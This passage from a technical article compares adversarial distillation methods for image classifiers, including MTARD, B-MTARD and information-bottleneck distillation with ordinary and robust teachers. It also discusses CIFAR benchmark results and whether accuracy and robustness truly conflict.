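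The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, for a ResNet-18. ALP, MART and HAT are variants of adversarial training. The teacher has the same architecture as the student, so these experiments do not make the network smaller.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with the term | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP | 83.7% / 51.8% | 88.3% / 52.6% | 51.4% / 30.0% | 63.2% / 31.8% |
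| TRADES | 81.1% / 53.5% | 87.5% / 54.7% | 56.0% / 25.4% | 67.3% / 30.1% |
| MART | 82.3% / 55.4% | 88.7% / 54.6% | 54.9% / 32.2% | 63.8% / 32.5% |
| HAT | 83.9% / 49.8% | 88.3% / 52.2% | 59.0% / 26.5% | 64.5% / 28.0% |

Clean accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points, and robust accuracy rose too in seven of the eight comparisons. One would not expect robust accuracy to rise if the student had regained fragile features.

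It probably hadn't regained many of them, because the second half of the added term penalises them. Suppose one of the teacher's activations is the predictive but fragile average of 10,000 weak pixels from the earlier invented task, and the student computes $c$ times that average. The average squared mismatch is $(1-c)^2$ on clean pictures and $(1-c)^2+3.6c$ on attacked ones. Their sum is smallest at $c=0.1$, so the student should use a tenth of the fragile feature and approximate the rest of the activation from sturdier features.

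The paper's tests with attacks computed on another network support this reading. Perturbations computed on a WideResNet cut an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.4% to 8.2%. They cut the TRADES network's accuracy by only 1.2 points, from 81.1% to 79.9%, and the accuracy of the TRADES network with the added term by the same amount, from 87.5% to 86.3%. If the extra 6.4 points of clean accuracy had come from fragile patterns that ordinary networks share, these perturbations should have removed much of the gain. It seems more likely that the ordinary teacher's activations are a more informative target than the labels.

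Even so, Cao and colleagues found that a larger λ raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, which they attributed to the student's reliance on non-robust features. They tested with PGD, FGSM and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, but not with AutoAttack. The omission matters because another method with an ordinary teacher looks good under weak attacks but much worse under AutoAttack.

### One teacher for each kind of picture

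Multi-Teacher Adversarial Robustness Distillation (MTARD) is designed for small students. Zhao, Yu and colleagues, in *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, introduced it in 2022. It makes each teacher responsible for the pictures it handles well:

1. Attack the student with ten-step PGD to get a perturbed picture $x'$.
2. Train the student to match the ordinary teacher's soft labels on the clean picture.
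3. Train it to match the robust teacher's soft labels on the perturbed picture.
4. Adjust the weights on the two losses.

The total loss at training step $t$ is

$$w_{\text{nat}}(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(x),p_{\text{ord}}(x)\big)+w_{\text{adv}}(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(x'),p_{\text{rob}}(x')\big).$$

With fixed weights, the student might learn quickly from one teacher and neglect the other. MTARD therefore divides each loss by its value at the start of training, to find how much of the original mismatch remains, and gives more weight to whichever loss has fallen less. If 20% of the clean loss and 60% of the adversarial loss remain, the target weight for the adversarial loss is $0.6/(0.2+0.6)=75\%$. The weight moves only a fortieth of the way towards this target at each step, so it follows the trend rather than the noise of single batches.

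For CIFAR-10, the ordinary teacher was a ResNet-56 with 93.18% clean accuracy, and the robust teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, with 84.91%. The students were a ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV2. Zhao and colleagues judged them mainly by a score that combines clean and robust accuracy. For the MobileNetV2 under Square Attack, MTARD raised this score over earlier methods by up to 6.87 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.12 on CIFAR-100. But a combined score can rise while robust accuracy falls. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) concluded that MTARD achieves high clean accuracy but is seldom the most robust method.

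*Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) introduces the successor, B-MTARD, which keeps the moving weights and also adjusts each teacher's temperature. An ordinary teacher is usually much more confident than a robust one, so their soft labels carry different amounts of information about the wrong classes. B-MTARD measures this by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when every class is equally likely. The cat picture with logits of 5, 2 and 0 has an entropy of 0.23 at temperature 1 and 0.97 at temperature 4. B-MTARD raises a teacher's temperature by 0.001 whenever that teacher's entropy is below the student's, and lowers it by 0.001 whenever the entropy is above the student's.

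Neither adjustment removes the conflict between the two targets. Suppose the ordinary teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on the clean picture and the robust teacher gives it 0.55 on the perturbed one. A student that matches both must change its probability by 0.44 within the perturbation limit. ARD uses a single fixed target, so it trains the student to keep that probability constant. The more steeply the student's output changes, the more an attacker can achieve with a small perturbation.

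### The information bottleneck

In July 2026, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, added an ordinary teacher to an earlier method with one robust teacher, information bottleneck distillation (IBD). An information bottleneck is a limit on how much a network's internal representation $Z$ keeps about its input $X$. The aim is to maximise

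$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\, I(X;Z),$$

where $Y$ is the label and $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A representation that keeps only what helps to predict the label should leave an attacker less to manipulate.

Mutual information is hard to compute in a deep network, so IBD replaces the first term with a loss for matching the robust teacher's soft labels, and the second with a loss for matching that teacher's activations on perturbed pictures. The resulting loss does not directly limit information. In practice, IBD is adversarial distillation with both soft labels and activations as targets.

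Takahashi and colleagues tried two ways to add the ordinary teacher. Their "joint distillation" loss can be written as

$$(1-\alpha)\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x),p_{\text{ord}}(x))+\beta D_{\text{ord}}(x)\big]+\alpha\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x'),p_{\text{rob}}(x'))+\beta D_{\text{rob}}(x')\big],$$

with α = 0.9 and β = 0.8. Each $D$ is a weighted sum of squared differences between the student's and a teacher's activations, and the network learns which of the student's layers to compare with which of the teacher's. "Double distillation" takes only soft labels from the ordinary teacher, so it leaves out $D_{\text{ord}}$. In both versions the ordinary teacher has a small say, since clean pictures get a tenth of the weight.

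Training used ten-step PGD at 8/255, and the tests used FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and AutoAttack. These results are for a ResNet-18 student. RSLAD and IBD are the methods that use only a robust teacher.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.40% | 58.14% | 51.47% | 47.76% | 56.21% | 25.48% |
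| RSLAD | 83.40% | 59.99% | 54.69% | 51.49% | 58.05% | 28.39% |
| IBD | 83.62% | 60.65% | 54.69% | 51.78% | 58.28% | 29.04% |
| B-MTARD | 89.52% | 60.31% | 50.91% | 45.12% | 65.25% | 23.06% |
| Double distillation | 84.08% | 60.84% | 54.71% | 51.69% | 59.09% | 28.26% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 60.86% | 54.77% | 51.89% | 59.45% | 28.79% |

Joint distillation was more accurate than IBD on CIFAR-10, by 0.40 points on clean images and 0.11 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it was 1.17 points more accurate on clean images but 0.25 points less accurate under AutoAttack. It takes about one and a half times as long to train.

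Even these small gains depend on the settings. Takahashi and colleagues ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, which is low if either figure is low. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, joint distillation scored 64.16 and IBD 63.96. But when they lowered α to 0.85, IBD scored 64.19 with no ordinary teacher at all. (The paper also gives RSLAD a score of 62.91, although its two accuracies work out at 63.67.)

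The second teacher helped least with the smallest student, where an engineer would most want the help. With a student of 21 million parameters, about half as many as the teacher, joint distillation gave 1.15 points more clean accuracy than IBD and 0.16 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. With a student of 1 million parameters, it gave 0.69 points more clean accuracy and 0.74 points less under AutoAttack. Double distillation barely changed either accuracy for that student. Takahashi and colleagues suggested that a larger student can better handle information from two very different teachers.

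### What the extra accuracy costs

B-MTARD clearly traded robustness for clean accuracy. Compared with RSLAD on CIFAR-10, it gained 6.1 points of clean accuracy but lost 6.4 points under AutoAttack, which left it less robust than plain adversarial training. The loss was 3.8 points under PGD, and there was none under FGSM. Anyone who tested only with FGSM would conclude that the second teacher had improved both clean and robust accuracy.

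Differences between teachers or training schedules could account for part of that gap, but Takahashi and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, in which they added only B-MTARD's balancing rules to joint distillation. Clean accuracy rose from 84.02% to 86.77%. Accuracy under FGSM stayed at 60.86%, accuracy under PGD fell by 2.2 points, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.89% to 47.14%. Although the rules were meant to balance the teachers, they shifted the student towards the ordinary one, and it lost 1.7 points of accuracy under AutoAttack for each point of clean accuracy it gained.

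An ordinary teacher may not be necessary for this exchange. Adding a small weight on the true labels to ARD had a similar effect, and a confident teacher's soft labels on clean pictures are close to the true labels. Takahashi and colleagues did not test the natural control, which would have been to use true labels in place of the ordinary teacher. AdaAD, with one robust teacher, reached 86.75% clean accuracy and 50.06% under AutoAttack. This also compares well with any of the two-teacher students in the table, though the teachers differed.

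Vanilla Feature Distillation is the best candidate for a real improvement in both clean and robust accuracy. Its gains are large, and unlike MTARD, it trains the student to give the same activations on clean and perturbed images. I would want to see AutoAttack results before believing it, since a gain of about a point under PGD could easily become a loss under AutoAttack.

### Whether the conflict is in the data

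Tsipras and colleagues had proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in their invented task. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image datasets are different, because pictures of different classes are far apart. They measured the L∞ distance from every CIFAR-10 training picture to the nearest one of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 levels out of 255, while the usual attack changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels. Test pictures were at least 0.220 away from training pictures of other classes. Handwritten digits, house numbers and Restricted ImageNet gave similar results once the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

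If classes are this far apart, a classifier with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness must exist. One such classifier measures a picture's distance to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. A clean picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 54 levels from every other class. After an attack of 8 levels, it is at most 8 from the cats and at least 46 from the other classes, so the answer stays the same. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply here because their classes overlap. Their strong pixel is sometimes wrong, and random noise can give a weak pixel any value.

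Finding the "nearest possible member" would require a list of all possible cats, which nobody has, and a new cat may well be closer to some dog in the training set than to any cat in it. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements cover particular sets of pictures and do not guarantee perfect accuracy on new ones. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which generalise badly.

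Their CIFAR-10 experiments support that diagnosis. An adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of clean training pictures and about 93% of attacked ones correctly, so accuracy and robustness hardly conflicted on the training set. On test pictures, the figures fell to 83.51% and 43.51%. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, raised a TRADES network's test accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69% on clean pictures and from 48.58% to 52.32% under ten-step PGD. On pictures of house numbers, dropout raised another TRADES network's clean accuracy by 2 points and its robust accuracy by 8. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4. Some of the improvement may also come just from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping can do as well.

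*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) answers the existence argument more directly. It argues that enough data to learn an accurate classifier may not be enough to learn a robust one, even if a robust one exists. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem describes a family of tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% test accuracy on these tasks, because the sign of one particular input value gives the label in all of them, but the paper argues that learning the robust classifier takes more data.

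Both positions could be right about CIFAR-10. An accurate and robust classifier may exist, but the 50,000 training pictures may be enough to learn only the non-robust features and too few to learn the robust ones that could replace them. In that case, more pictures, or a teacher trained on more pictures, should improve both ordinary and robust accuracy. An ordinary teacher trained on the same 50,000 pictures would help less, and much of what it could add to the robust teacher's training signal may come from non-robust features.
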